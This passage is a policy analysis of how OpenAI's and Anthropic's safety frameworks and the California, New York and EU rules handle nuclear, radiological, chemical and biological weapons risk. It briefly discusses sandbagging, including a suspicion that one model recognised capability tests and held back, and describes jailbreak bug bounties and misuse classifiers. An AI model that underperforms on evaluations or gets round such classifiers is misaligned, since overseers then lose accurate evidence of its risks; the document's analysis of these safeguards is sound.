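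OpenAI's safeguards for biological and chemical risk also give some protection against nuclear and radiological risk. Once a model reaches High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI has to secure its weights to the High standard, which also protects the model's nuclear knowledge from theft. However, a misuse monitor that OpenAI built to recognise dangerous biological requests may miss nuclear ones. The protection also depends on a model's biological capability staying ahead of its nuclear capability. A specialised model that was strong in nuclear engineering and weak in biology would not be covered, though none of OpenAI's general-purpose models is likely to fit that description.

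The effect of research status also depends on who does the research. The beta framework assigned evaluation, forecasting and the search for unknown risks to a Preparedness team, which was to report monthly. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains. A reorganisation matters more for a Research Category than for a tracked one, because people would notice missing evaluations of a tracked capability at the next release but might not notice slow progress on a threat model for years.

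### Reactions to the change

Early commentary focused more on other parts of version 2. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, because that was the only category in which reaching High required safeguards against a misaligned model (one that causes harm by itself). It also criticized OpenAI for saying little about the evaluations and not working out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. These complaints concern how well the framework handles the risks it tracks, and adding nuclear weapons to the tracked categories would not have addressed any of them.

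Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this change, and his acceptance carries some weight because he criticised other changes in version 2 and was sceptical of the revision as a whole. It is consistent with what he wrote about Google DeepMind's first framework, when he thought biological risk was much scarier than the other three.

There is still a case against the move, based largely on OpenAI's own practice. The company moved a risk it considers extremely severe to a looser regime, apparently because it could not measure the risk well, but uncertainty about a severe risk is usually a reason for more caution. When OpenAI can't get a reliable result from a model that may be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, one of its options is to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. It could have treated nuclear capability the same way, by setting a provisional threshold and assuming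 the worst when tests were inconclusive.

OpenAI could reply that an upper bound needs a basis. With sandbagging, the company has a working test but doubts the score. It lacks a complete test for nuclear risk, and assuming the worst could mean treating every advanced model as a nuclear danger, which would be expensive and probably wrong as long as fissile material remains scarce. This reply is fairly strong for nuclear weapons but much weaker for radiological ones, where neither secrecy nor the need for fissile material is an obstacle.

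Biology also shows that a capability can be partly measurable. Two outside organisations assessed GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capability. Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress, and Mowshowitz suspected that the model had recognised the tests and held back. If he is right, those results understate what the model can do. OpenAI nevertheless keeps biology on the tracked list and makes decisions on imperfect evidence. Evidence about nuclear capability may be so much worse that a threshold would be useless, but OpenAI has not published enough about its nuclear research for outsiders to judge.

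OpenAI could also base a threshold on tests that it can't run itself. It could commit to withholding a model until evaluators with security clearances had examined it, and publish only whether they objected. In practice, this would give the government a say over the release, which OpenAI may not want and the government may not have the staff to exercise. But it would address the secrecy problem that OpenAI gave as a reason for the change.

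## Anthropic's move from all four to chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI moved them to a Research Category. Anthropic's policy now mentions them only in its changelog. The latest known version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, and the category seems to have stayed the same since. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about Anthropic's August risk report, lists chemical and biological weapons production as one of the report's three threat models.

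### How the category narrowed

The category began with biology. Anthropic used biology again in 2026 to explain the original policy, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model had enough biological skill to help create dangerous weapons. Version 2.0 of the policy named all four weapon types in October 2024. Alongside it, Anthropic published plans for ASL-3 safeguards meant to prevent severe harm from CBRN technologies in particular.

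By March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had two thresholds for the category, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. It then needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially strengthen a moderately resourced state programme by designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or removing technical barriers. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require the higher ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified.

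Both thresholds nominally applied to all four weapons, but Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered only biological weapons. A model would meet that definition if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. The definition of CBRN-3 was more general. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with only the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

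Anthropic also kept a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with organisations such as government AI safety institutes. The public therefore couldn't tell how many entries, if any, concerned nuclear or radiological weapons.

Anthropic also focused first on biology when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It later described the deployment measures as narrowly focused on certain CBRN tasks, and said that biological weapons had been a major initial focus of the tests and safeguards.

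The February 2026 rewrite brought the thresholds closer to this practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has separate table rows for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical/biological weapons production, and version 3.4 keeps both headings. The rows are usually called CB-1 (non-novel) and CB-2 (novel). For example, outside reviewers use the label CB-2 in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

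CB-1 is almost the same as CBRN-3, but Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added a requirement that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped beginners make a crude chemical weapon might therefore have reached CBRN-3 but not CB-1. CB-2 differs more from CBRN-4, even leaving aside a rewording in May 2026. The definition no longer names state programmes, and a model can't reach the threshold merely by speeding up work on known weapons.

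### The published reason

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic didn't explain why it had narrowed the category, although the policy's changelog refers readers to the announcement for the reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic came closest when it said that the ASL-3 deployment standard was primarily about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise.

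The explanation is in a footnote to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month. Anthropic wrote that it would focus on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being" because knowledge could speed up their development much more. It said radiological and nuclear threats were "more bottlenecked by access to materials", and that it was working with the US Department of Energy to make sure it modelled nuclear risk adequately. The footnote explains the scope of the report, not of the policy, but the report's sections follow the policy's categories, so Anthropic very probably had the same reasons for both.

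OpenAI also cited scarce materials, but its decision seems to have depended more on the difficulty of measuring nuclear capability. Anthropic's reason is that a would-be nuclear attacker mostly lacks materials, which a model can't supply. The model therefore adds less to the risk, and better tests alone wouldn't change that.

This reasoning works well for individuals and small groups but less well for governments, since a state may already have a nuclear industry and lack some of the expertise to turn it into a weapons programme. CBRN-4 was about state programmes, at least in its general wording, and the rewrite removed both state programmes and nuclear weapons. Like OpenAI's reasons, the materials argument is weaker for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones, but Anthropic treats the two together and doesn't address the difference.

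Anthropic appears to have decided which weapons to include by how much a model can contribute, rather than by the size of the possible harm alone. It gives priority to biological threats with pandemic potential and considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe on that scale. An attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks, and the authorities might detect the campaign before the total harm became catastrophic. Both rows still include chemical weapons but omit nuclear weapons, despite the harm nuclear weapons can do. Anthropic says it formed its views on chemical and biological threats with help from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and an expert workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

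### What CB-1 and CB-2 require

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has set out the measures it plans for each threshold and expects to carry out whatever other companies do. It also recommends more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe.

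| | CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | CB-2 (novel weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a novel weapon with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses; identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers on detection and response |
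| Recommendation for the industry | A strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | A similar argument that also holds for well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? | Yes, but without a guarantee | It doesn't say |

For CB-1, Anthropic's plan is close to its recommendation for the industry. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously and declines to guarantee this only because attackers keep adapting. The gap is much wider for CB-2. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against capable, well-funded attackers, but for itself it promises only to match or exceed ASL-3. It states that ASL-3 security isn't designed to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, around ten non-state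 groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could therefore carry out its CB-2 plan in full and still fall short of what it thinks the industry should do.

Neither row commits Anthropic to holding back a model, whereas version 2.2 required ASL-3 safeguards before deployment for a model that passed CBRN-3. Anthropic still commits to delaying development or release in certain competitive situations, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could reach CB-2 without meeting that definition. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it hasn't committed to one.

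Anthropic's firmer commitment is to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers at least the threats in its table. For each threat, it gives its evidence about the models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and says whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold. It must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For this comparison, it names the risks of chemical and biological weapons production, misalignment and automated research, so a new model that was better mainly at nuclear engineering wouldn't clearly trigger an extra analysis.

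### What the ASL-3 safeguards cover

The main ASL-3 safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous material. Anthropic trains them to recognise the uses of concern in its threat models, where the weapons are now chemical and biological. Some legitimate work needs the blocked material, so Anthropic grants exemptions, which it vets by hand. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and people with US Secret or Top Secret clearances can use a government version of Claude without the classifiers.

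Anthropic tests the classifiers by paying outside hackers to defeat them. Participants try to get useful answers to eight harmful biological questions, and Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. On average, more than 100 hackers a month had taken part since May 2025. Anthropic also hires firms to search criminal forums and markets for jailbreaks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and for access stolen from organisations with exemptions. Its 2024 plans included slower monitoring that would examine answers after the model had given them, but by February 2026 Anthropic had put less emphasis on this because the results had rarely been useful enough to act on.

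By February, Anthropic's category for chemical and biological weapons focused mostly on biology in practice. The bug bounty uses only biological questions. The February report's summary of capability tests is supposed to cover both kinds of weapon, but it lists a bioweapons planning trial, interviews by biosecurity specialists, virology tasks and general tests of laboratory biology. Anthropic says it will keep examining chemical threats.

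ASL-3 also includes security for the model's weights. Among other measures, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to them, allows only approved software on staff devices, and limits how quickly data can leave sensitive systems. As at OpenAI, these measures also protect the model's nuclear knowledge from theft.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. This was a serious failure of a safeguard Anthropic had promised. The public learned of it from a report that Anthropic's policy requires, in a section on chemical and biological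 weapons. The report has no equivalent section where Anthropic would have to disclose a failure of its nuclear safeguards.

### What still covers nuclear and radiological weapons

Anthropic's Usage Policy, which customers must follow, still prohibits all four kinds of weapons work. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests in general. These measures make it unlikely that Claude would knowingly help an ordinary user with a radiological or nuclear weapon. But Anthropic considers them sufficient on their own only for its less capable models. It added the classifiers for stronger models because people can persuade a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

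It isn't clear how far the classifiers protect against nuclear and radiological misuse. Anthropic planned them in 2024 for CBRN risks and described the measures it activated in 2025 in the same terms, so they may still block some nuclear requests. But in version 3.4 Anthropic commits to keeping the classifiers robust against chemical and biological misuse, and the public tests are about biology. A universal jailbreak that Anthropic finds through a biological question would probably have worked on nuclear questions too, so fixing it may also protect against nuclear misuse.

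Anthropic also investigates misuse after it happens. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development. None of these areas is nuclear or radiological, and chemical weapons aren't named either. This could mean that nobody tried, that Anthropic caught nobody, or that it left such cases out, so the list is weak evidence about how common these attempts are.

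The policy's threshold for automated research and development might also cover nuclear weapons. It applies to models that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples. A model that could do most of the work of a national weapons laboratory would seem to qualify. The industry recommendation for this threshold covers users backed by leading states, a group that Anthropic doesn't mention for CB-1 or CB-2.

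For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold, not weapons research, because models are probably strongest in AI research and progress there is easier to assess than in other fields. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that likely involve automation. Neither condition refers to weapons. Anthropic reasons that automated AI research could make every other danger on the list arrive very quickly, so watching AI research should give some warning of the rest. That may be true of a sudden, general leap in ability, but a model could become a useful assistant to a nuclear programme long before it could replace Anthropic's research staff.

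### Whether the narrower category is justified

The best case for the change is that the old category implied broader coverage than Anthropic provided. Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 was biological, and its ASL-3 testing prioritized biology. A reader who saw "nuclear" in the threshold might have assumed that a nuclear finding would trigger new safeguards, but the published definition of CBRN-4 made that impossible. By naming only the risks it tests, Anthropic now gives outsiders a more accurate picture than it did before, and arguably a more accurate one than Google DeepMind, which includes nuclear weapons under a threshold that nuclear capability alone is unlikely to reach.

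The narrower threshold may also make better use of Anthropic's effort. Specialist tests are slow and expensive, and classifiers can block legitimate scientists as well as attackers. If biological attackers mainly lack knowledge and nuclear attackers mainly lack materials, an hour of work on biological safeguards probably prevents more harm than an hour on nuclear ones. Anthropic hasn't relaxed its ban on helping with nuclear or radiological weapons, so narrowing the threshold adds little risk as long as the materials stay hard to get.

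The objection is that a risk without a threshold has no published trigger for action. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what safeguards the company would add, or whether it would tell the public, if it found that a model could greatly help a nuclear programme. The company also hasn't said what evidence would change the position it holds for "the time being". OpenAI's Research Category is weak, but it describes the nuclear capability of concern and mentions possible responses. Anthropic used to have something similar, a watch list that included cyberattack capabilities. Version 3.4 has no such list, so a risk either has a full row in the table or isn't mentioned.

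Specialists in weapons control still regard the nuclear question as open. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an April meeting in California where more than 100 experts discussed how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. The experts weren't judging Anthropic's thresholds, and AI can affect nuclear risk without helping anyone build a bomb. The meeting is a reason to keep nuclear risk under review, but it doesn't show that a threshold is needed now.

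Anthropic could reply that thresholds have been poor triggers even in biology. It found the levels it set in advance far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The secrecy OpenAI cited would probably make a nuclear threshold even harder to apply, so Anthropic might do better to act on what government testers find. It can add a threat to its risk reports at any time, and each report has to give the criteria Anthropic used to choose which threats to cover.

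This is a good argument against relying on a precise nuclear test, but Anthropic's experience with biology shows that a threshold can be useful without one. In May 2025 the company couldn't establish whether Claude Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3. Its policy required it to act as though the model had, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic has no set response today to the same uncertainty about a model's nuclear ability. It could fix this without restoring the old category. It could bring back its list of capabilities under investigation, add nuclear and radiological weapons to it, and commit to reconsidering a threshold if government experts found that a model could substantially help someone obtain or use the materials.

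## The laws that keep all four together

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category. Of these four, OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons in their main safety policies, so each publishes a second framework for legal purposes that covers them all.

### The legal definitions

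*California SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of model behaviour, one of which is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to the California State Assembly's summary of the bill.

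New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, signed in March 2026, has the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the two states also require identical safety frameworks. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

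In both laws, "expert-level" describes the quality of the help, whoever receives it. A model could create a catastrophic risk by guiding a beginner, a trained chemist or a foreign government's weapons programme. Google DeepMind's threshold covers only actors with low to medium resources, so the state laws cover a wider range of actors.

The $1 billion figure matters most for radiological weapons. A dirty bomb might kill few people but contaminate enough property to exceed that amount. The same attack could fall short of the much higher minimum in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

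Both states exclude information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company can invoke the exclusion if a textbook contains the same information, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. For nuclear weapons, the exclusion covers the published basics of bomb design but not the classified know-how, which most evaluators are least able to check.

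The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, names CBRN as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that companies that sign the Code must follow a structured process to find risks from their own models, and must also consider the four specified risks whatever that process finds. The Code's CBRN entry covers attacks and accidents, and concerns models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they can do. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, defines systemic risk by its significant effect on the EU market, including harm to health, safety or society that can spread at scale.

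| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm floor | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California |
| Help covered | Lowering barriers to CBRN attacks or accidents, or increasing their impact | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Same as California |
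| Legal force | Voluntary way of meeting binding duties in the AI Act | Binding | Binding |
| In effect from | 2 August 2025 (the AI Act's duties) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

Lawmakers have less reason than companies to narrow the category because they can name the harms they care about and leave developers to design a test for each weapon. Their evidence may still have been mostly about biological risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the leaders of California's expert report on frontier AI, who wrote that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks from novices had grown. But the advocacy group's own example of company disclosures from that year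 is about biological threats.

### Whether the laws require a nuclear threshold

In both states, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Since help with a nuclear weapon can be a catastrophic risk, this requirement could be read as a duty to set a nuclear threshold.

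However, the California Legislature's own analysis described the bill as setting no particular standards for these disclosures and only requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could comply by explaining that it has no nuclear threshold. The analysis doesn't bind courts, but it fits the wording of the law, which refers to the thresholds a developer uses and doesn't list any it must adopt.

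The EU Code goes further, because it calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers for each specified risk. But it treats CBRN as a single risk, so a company might satisfy it with tiers that mention only biological and chemical weapons. METR's (2025) example framework, based mainly on the Code, also has a section for estimating when a company's models will reach higher tiers, but a company with no nuclear tier couldn't make that estimate for nuclear risk.

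The state laws add some duties that apply to all four weapons regardless of thresholds. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. If a model contributes to a catastrophe involving any of the four, the developer must report it within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that removed nuclear weapons from its legal framework would have to explain why.

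New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These penalties make a legal framework harder to ignore than a voluntary policy. They also give companies a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment to research nuclear risk is much easier to keep than a commitment to test for it before every release. Americans for Responsible Innovation also says that California has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their own commitments.

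### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under the California law and the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI lists CBRN as one of four systemic risk categories and describes it in nearly the same words as the Code. It also adopts California's minimum threshold for harm, but refers only to more than 50 fatalities, whereas California also counts serious injuries. OpenAI says its definition includes harm at that level, which doesn't rule out injuries, but the omission is odd because chemical weapons can injure many more people than they kill.

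OpenAI divides CBRN capability into three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that offer little beyond public information, or that give experts minor help. Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*.

None of the tiers mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. Tier 3 includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, which could cover a radiological one, but OpenAI's only example is a biological agent. For nuclear and radiological risks, OpenAI repeats its argument about secrecy and physical barriers, and commits to keep developing threat models and to consult national security specialists on how to assess the risks. It had promised nearly the same when it made these risks a Research Category in April 2025.

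The much lower minimum for harm doesn't seem to have changed the thresholds either. OpenAI's legal definition starts at around 50 deaths and its voluntary one at thousands, yet both documents use almost the same test for whether a model helps a novice create a biological or chemical threat. A model that could help with a small chemical attack but not a very large one would be a concern under the legal definition but not the voluntary one. OpenAI has no separate tier for such a model, unlike Google DeepMind, which added a level for significant but less than severe harm in April 2026.

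OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining systemic risk is above an acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce it. The rule applies to the whole CBRN category, so a serious nuclear finding could in principle stop a release. OpenAI also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of CBRN harms. But it decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers, together with safety margins and other evidence. The tiers offer almost no guidance on nuclear weapons, so the decision would depend on the judgement of OpenAI's staff and any experts they consulted.

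### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, two months before it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework describes how it assesses and mitigates cyberattacks, all four CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework also sets out a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) also reported that the system covers nuclear risks. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework's scope, which then included all four of the EU's specified risks.

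The *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy addresses events at least as bad as COVID-19, whereas an attack that seriously injures 51 people meets the California law's threshold.

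Anthropic's voluntary policy has no commitment to evaluate nuclear or radiological risk, but the company says its legal framework covers assessing and mitigating both. On paper, this partly reverses the narrowing to chemical and biological risk, and it is a firmer commitment than OpenAI's promise of further research. How much it changes depends on the framework's tiers, and Anthropic describes a tiered system for the whole set of risks without mentioning any particular nuclear or radiological capability that would trigger stronger safeguards.

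| Document | Commitment on nuclear and radiological risk | Threshold for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Research and threat modelling | None |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Research, threat modelling and consultation; a general rule against unacceptable remaining risk | No tier names it |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | None | None |
| Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* | Assessment and mitigation, within a tiered system | None specified in Anthropic's descriptions |

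Anthropic may have found it easier to narrow its voluntary policy in February 2026 because it already had a legally binding compliance framework covering all four types of weapon, so it wasn't dropping nuclear and radiological risk altogether. Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason. When it announced the compliance framework, it praised the California law for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But the law protects only what a company puts in its compliance framework, and the thresholds Anthropic changed in February were in its voluntary policy.

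### One framework or two

In its policy, Anthropic argues for two documents so that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* can stay focused on its central measures against the risks the company considers most serious, rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. This makes practical sense because if Anthropic had to treat every risk above California's threshold as a catastrophe in its main policy, it would divert effort from preventing a pandemic to preventing attacks that might injure dozens of people. Laws also change for reasons unrelated to AI capabilities, and a company with one document would have to revise its core policy each time.

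A separate voluntary policy can also be stricter than the law. OpenAI uses the *Preparedness Framework* partly for practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and doesn't limit it to models above a legal computing threshold. If the company had only a legal document, its lawyers might want to remove any promise that wasn't legally required.

Readers can't easily tell which document governs a release. OpenAI says only that its two documents together describe its practices, and gives no rule for cases where they lead to different answers. Anthropic distinguishes its voluntary policy from its legal framework more clearly and lists the scope of each on the same page, but it doesn't explain there how a finding under one affects a decision under the other.

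An OpenAI model probably has to satisfy both the company's voluntary framework and its legal one, since a voluntary policy can't excuse a company from the law and a legal minimum doesn't cancel stricter promises. That works well for biological weapons, where the two documents contain similar thresholds, but poorly for nuclear weapons. Suppose OpenAI found that a model could give substantial help to a state's secret nuclear programme. The voluntary framework would suggest consulting the government and perhaps adding safeguards, and the legal framework would require a judgement about acceptable risk without a nuclear tier to base it on, so the public couldn't tell from the two documents what OpenAI would do.

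Google DeepMind mostly avoids this problem because its main framework already names all four types of weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce it without merging their documents. In each release report, they could say whether they assessed nuclear and radiological capability, under which framework, and what they concluded, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The California and New York laws allow developers to redact published documents for public safety or national security, so the need for secrecy doesn't prevent such a short statement.

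New York may eventually require companies to report on each weapon separately, although that alone wouldn't oblige them to set a nuclear threshold. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Congress might act first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the US government's aim of replacing differing state laws with a single national framework, and finds that the state proposals that succeeded were modest and mirrored industry practice. If Congress follows the same pattern, it will probably keep all four weapons in the definition and let companies decide how closely to examine each.

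## Whether the four kinds of weapon belong in one category

A legislature can put four weapons in one definition without working out how to test for them, but a company that sets a capability threshold has to decide how much harm counts, which attackers it has in mind, and how it will know when a model helps them. The answers differ for each weapon, and OpenAI's pairing of biological with chemical and nuclear with radiological doesn't capture the differences well. Nuclear capability is hard to test outside government. Radiological capability is easier to test, but an attack might not do enough damage to count. Chemical weapons suit the companies' lower thresholds but hardly fit the upper ones. Biological weapons are the only kind without any of these problems.

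### OpenAI's criteria, weapon by weapon

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of its criteria. It applied the criteria to whole categories and hasn't published an answer for each kind of weapon, so most of the answers in the table below are judgements. A dagger (†) marks answers that go beyond what OpenAI has written. The biological column has no daggers because OpenAI gives biological threats priority within a category it tracks, which must therefore meet all five criteria.

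| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes† | Yes for a small attack, doubtful for a severe one† | Doubtful for small groups, more likely for states† |
| Measurable | Yes | Yes, though OpenAI mainly tests biology† | Yes† | Not fully outside a classified setting |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, for the largest attacks† | Only through economic damage, if at all† | Yes |
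| Net new | Yes | Yes for mass-casualty attacks, no for small ones† | Yes† | Yes, if the model helps an actor who couldn't otherwise get a weapon† |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes† | Partly† | Yes† |

Past attacks help in assessing the "net new" row. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database of plots by non-state actors. In 387 chemical plots, the plotters apparently meant to release an agent. They did so in 214 of them, but only 11 attacks caused 100 or more casualties. People can therefore carry out small chemical attacks without AI, and a model that only helped with another small attack would add nothing new in OpenAI's sense. But OpenAI's criterion also includes scale, and an attack that gravely injured thousands would be new for almost any terrorist group.

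The same database has 89 biological plots, of which 23 led to the use of an agent and none caused 100 or more casualties. Radiological attacks are rarer still, with 42 plots and 3 uses. OpenAI and Anthropic put biological weapons first because of the harm a contagious agent could do, though terrorists have never come close to causing harm on that scale. Potential harm is a reasonable basis for a policy about future models. It also means that a low number of past casualties isn't enough reason to exclude radiological weapons, because the same reasoning would exclude biological weapons.

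Whether nuclear risk is plausible depends on the attacker. A better explanation won't enable a small group without fissile material to build a bomb, but it might save years of work for a government with reactors and trained engineers. OpenAI's description of the nuclear capability is broad enough to include such a government, so it would be odd for the company to call the path implausible.

OpenAI's published reasons for moving nuclear and radiological weapons to research status mostly concern nuclear weapons. Of the obstacles it lists, only the legal controls clearly apply to a dirty bomb, because someone building one would need licensed radioactive sources. Yet OpenAI presents the same list as applying to "nuclear and radiological threats" in its legal framework of May 2026.

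If the table is right, nuclear capability falls short because it is hard to measure, and radiological capability because the harm would not be severe enough. Testers with security clearances could help measure nuclear capability, but only evidence about how much damage an attack could do would settle the radiological question. OpenAI puts both in one Research Category, so it has never had to say what would change its assessment of each.

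There is still a practical case for keeping nuclear and radiological weapons together. When Gupta and colleagues recruited specialists to judge attack plans, the nuclear and radiological parts had largely the same technical experts. A company can use one team, one set of government contacts and one refusal policy for both. But a threshold has to describe a harm, and the harms from these two kinds of weapon are very different.

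### How much harm is enough

The companies set their minimum levels of harm in quite different ways.

| Company and threshold | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, all Tracked Categories | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Critical for biological and chemical | A highly dangerous novel threat, for example one comparable to a new agent in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) list |
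| Anthropic, CB-1 | Serious potential for catastrophic damage, with no figure |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | "Severe scale", with no definition |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked Capability Level | Significant but not severe, with no definition |

The upper thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly equal. OpenAI expects that an agent in the CDC's top class could kill millions, and COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, did kill millions. Both thresholds are about a thousand times higher than OpenAI's general minimum for severe harm, so an attack that killed 5,000 people would meet that minimum but fall far short of Anthropic's CB-2. Anthropic's comparison is a little looser than a death toll, because it refers to the consequences of the pandemic, which included enormous economic and social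 disruption.

The minimum level of harm determines which of the four kinds of weapon are in the category in practice. Any of the four could meet the threshold in the California and New York laws. Radiological weapons would mostly fall short of OpenAI's threshold. If the threshold were harm on the scale of COVID-19, little would qualify except contagious biological agents and perhaps nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind names all four weapons but gives no figure for "severe scale", so nobody outside the company can tell whether 5,000 deaths would count, or how many of the four its threshold covers.

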